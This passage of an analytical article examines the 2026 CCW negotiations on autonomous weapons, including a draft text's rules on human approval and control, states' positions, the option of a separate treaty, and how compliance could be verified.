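The September text is not law, but if states adopted it unchanged as a protocol, its rules would differ for the three ways of using an autonomous weapon.

A force could have a person approve each attack, but would not have to. The duty to check AI-identified targets, which came closest to requiring approval, has been removed. Approval would not excuse an unlawful attack, so a crew that accepted a wrong target without the means to question it could still break the law.

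*Supervision with a veto* would also be allowed. Whether a force would have to keep the veto depends on the last component of paragraph 36, the ability to deactivate the weapon. Human Rights Watch does not list this component among the deletions, so it probably remains in some form. Like the US Senate's draft rules, it does not settle whether deactivation must work while the enemy is jamming the link.

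The hardest case is a weapon *released with prior limits only*. The text would prohibit such a weapon if it cannot comply with the law of war, for example because it cannot tell civilian objects from military ones where the force wants to use it. If it can comply, the text would restrict its use but not forbid its release. The sentence from Ireland and Norway requires human judgment, which a commander can exercise before launch by choosing a small area and a short time. In some places, though, complying with the law may require keeping someone able to call off the attack.

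Turkey put a permissive reading on record before the final session. It told the meeting that the references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase. It also said that paragraph 36 allows autonomous functions within limits that a human authorized beforehand, a position close to Wood's view of prior control.

The four aircraft over the strait could therefore attack after the jamming begins only if their commander had authorized it in advance. If the plan required the pilot's approval, the software could not remove that requirement, because only a human may change mission parameters. If the commander had authorized the aircraft to continue alone, the legality of an attack under the text would depend on the ordinary law of war and on what the commander knew about the ferries and fishing boats.

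In August the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) accepted the draft as a basis for negotiations, but said a binding instrument would need specific prohibitions and restrictions beyond existing law. The most important of these for the infantry fighting that Ramos describes is its proposed ban on weapons that target people, which the September text does not include.

### What the conference decided

The CCW's Review Conference opened on 16 November and ended early on Saturday, 21 November. Beforehand, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. A clear majority supported such a mandate.

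Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal for a protocol was weakened. The protocol became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and ninety minutes later neither phrase was in the text.

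The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will report in 2028 and may recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks either Russia or the United States can now veto any binding rule.

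He is right about the veto, though consensus would have let them veto a negotiated protocol too. A mandate to negotiate would have committed them to bargaining over the terms of a treaty, whereas the actual decision lets them spend two years disputing whether there should be one.

### Who wants binding rules

According to Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, Russia and the United States both oppose a new treaty mainly on the grounds that existing law is sufficient. Russia has pursued its opposition through disputes over procedure. At a preparatory meeting in September, it complained of observers who make "politicized" accusations against member states, according to the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In November it objected to the agenda and kept observers out, including the European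 Union. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Both positions also suit governments that want to keep the option of removing the human from the loop.

China's position is less clear. It wanted human judgment to come first in the disputed phrase, and it did not vote with Russia and the United States against negotiations in October. But China would give up little by supporting a ban on the weapons it calls unacceptable, because it defines them so narrowly.

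European states were divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing a protocol within a year. France preferred a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey resisted binding rules. France and Germany may have hoped to keep the great powers in the process, but a vaguer instrument would also restrict their own armed forces less.

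Supporters of binding rules argue that existing law leaves gaps in accountability because it places duties on states and people, not on machines. They also fear that the technology will develop faster than the talks progress. The UN human rights office adds that weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them.

The number of states on this side depends on the question. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 halfway through the conference in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, up from the 76 that supported opening negotiations in September. Løvold (2026) gives a figure of 130 for states that have at some time signalled support for a treaty, in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*.

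The largest number of states to support negotiations did so in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. On 29 October it voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW to advance to negotiations (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The resolution calls for "an instrument", so states that prefer voluntary guidelines could vote for it, and some of the 163 evidently did.

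Countries also struggle to agree on voluntary rules. At a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding declaration that affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. China and the United States did not endorse it.

### A treaty outside the CCW

States that want binding rules could negotiate them in a forum where no single country has a veto, as they did with landmines. In 1996 states tightened the CCW's rules on mines but did not ban them, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they signed a ban on anti-personnel mines in December 1997. States could also use the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted it days later.

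A separate treaty could restore provisions dropped from the September text, including a human check on targets and a ban on weapons that target people. It would bind the states that joined and might influence others. Richard Lennane, a Red Cross adviser, points out that global treaties have changed how states use chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines. An ally that joined could also refuse to take part in operations that used banned weapons, which would matter to a navy that usually fights in coalitions.

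The states building autonomous weapons could stay out of a treaty banning them. China, Russia and the United States never joined the landmine treaty, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have decided to leave it because they fear Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons could fail in the same way, keeping only the members that don't expect to need them.

Threatening to negotiate a separate treaty may still be useful. Russia and the United States have more influence in a forum with a veto, so they have some reason to make concessions to keep the talks there. The threat did not work in November, when Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico, they feared leaving with nothing. For the threat to work in 2028, they would have to show that they are ready to leave the forum.

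### How anyone could check

Any treaty that required human approval would need a way to check whether someone had given it. Wreckage sometimes helps, as it did at Zaporizhzhia, where the drones had no antennas through which a person could have sent approval. But when a drone does have an antenna, that doesn't show that anyone used it to approve the attack.

Inspectors could examine weapons before a war. Suppose a state declares that all 10,000 of its drones need human approval to attack, but 1 percent carry software that attacks without it. Inspectors who examined 300 drones at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of these. But the state could load that software onto all 10,000 the next day. Few states would welcome such inspections, and Turkey has insisted that the September text not require anyone to share source code or training data.

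Records of human approval would be harder to alter if a force logged every approval and gave an outside body a *hash* of the log each day. A hash is a short code computed from the log that reveals nothing about its contents. After a disputed attack, the force would disclose that day's log and the outside body would compute the hash again. A different result would show that the log had been changed. The method would not detect entries that were false when they were made, or an operator who approved everything without looking.

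How serious this is depends on the rule's purpose. No inspector checks in advance whether an army will obey the rule on proportionality, but commanders train their troops to follow it and courts can try people who do not. A duty to have a human approve attacks could work the same way, with the log as evidence. But it would do much less to reassure a state that plans to keep its operators only if its rival does, because that state needs to know before the fighting starts whether its rival will keep them.

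A narrower rule would be easier to check. States could prohibit weapons that search for targets but have no receiver through which a person could stop them. Investigators could confirm a violation by examining wreckage, as they did at Zaporizhzhia. The rule would outlaw the drones used there, if they chose their own targets, and probably the Harpy. It would not cover the jammed aircraft over the strait, because they have receivers, even though jamming blocks them.
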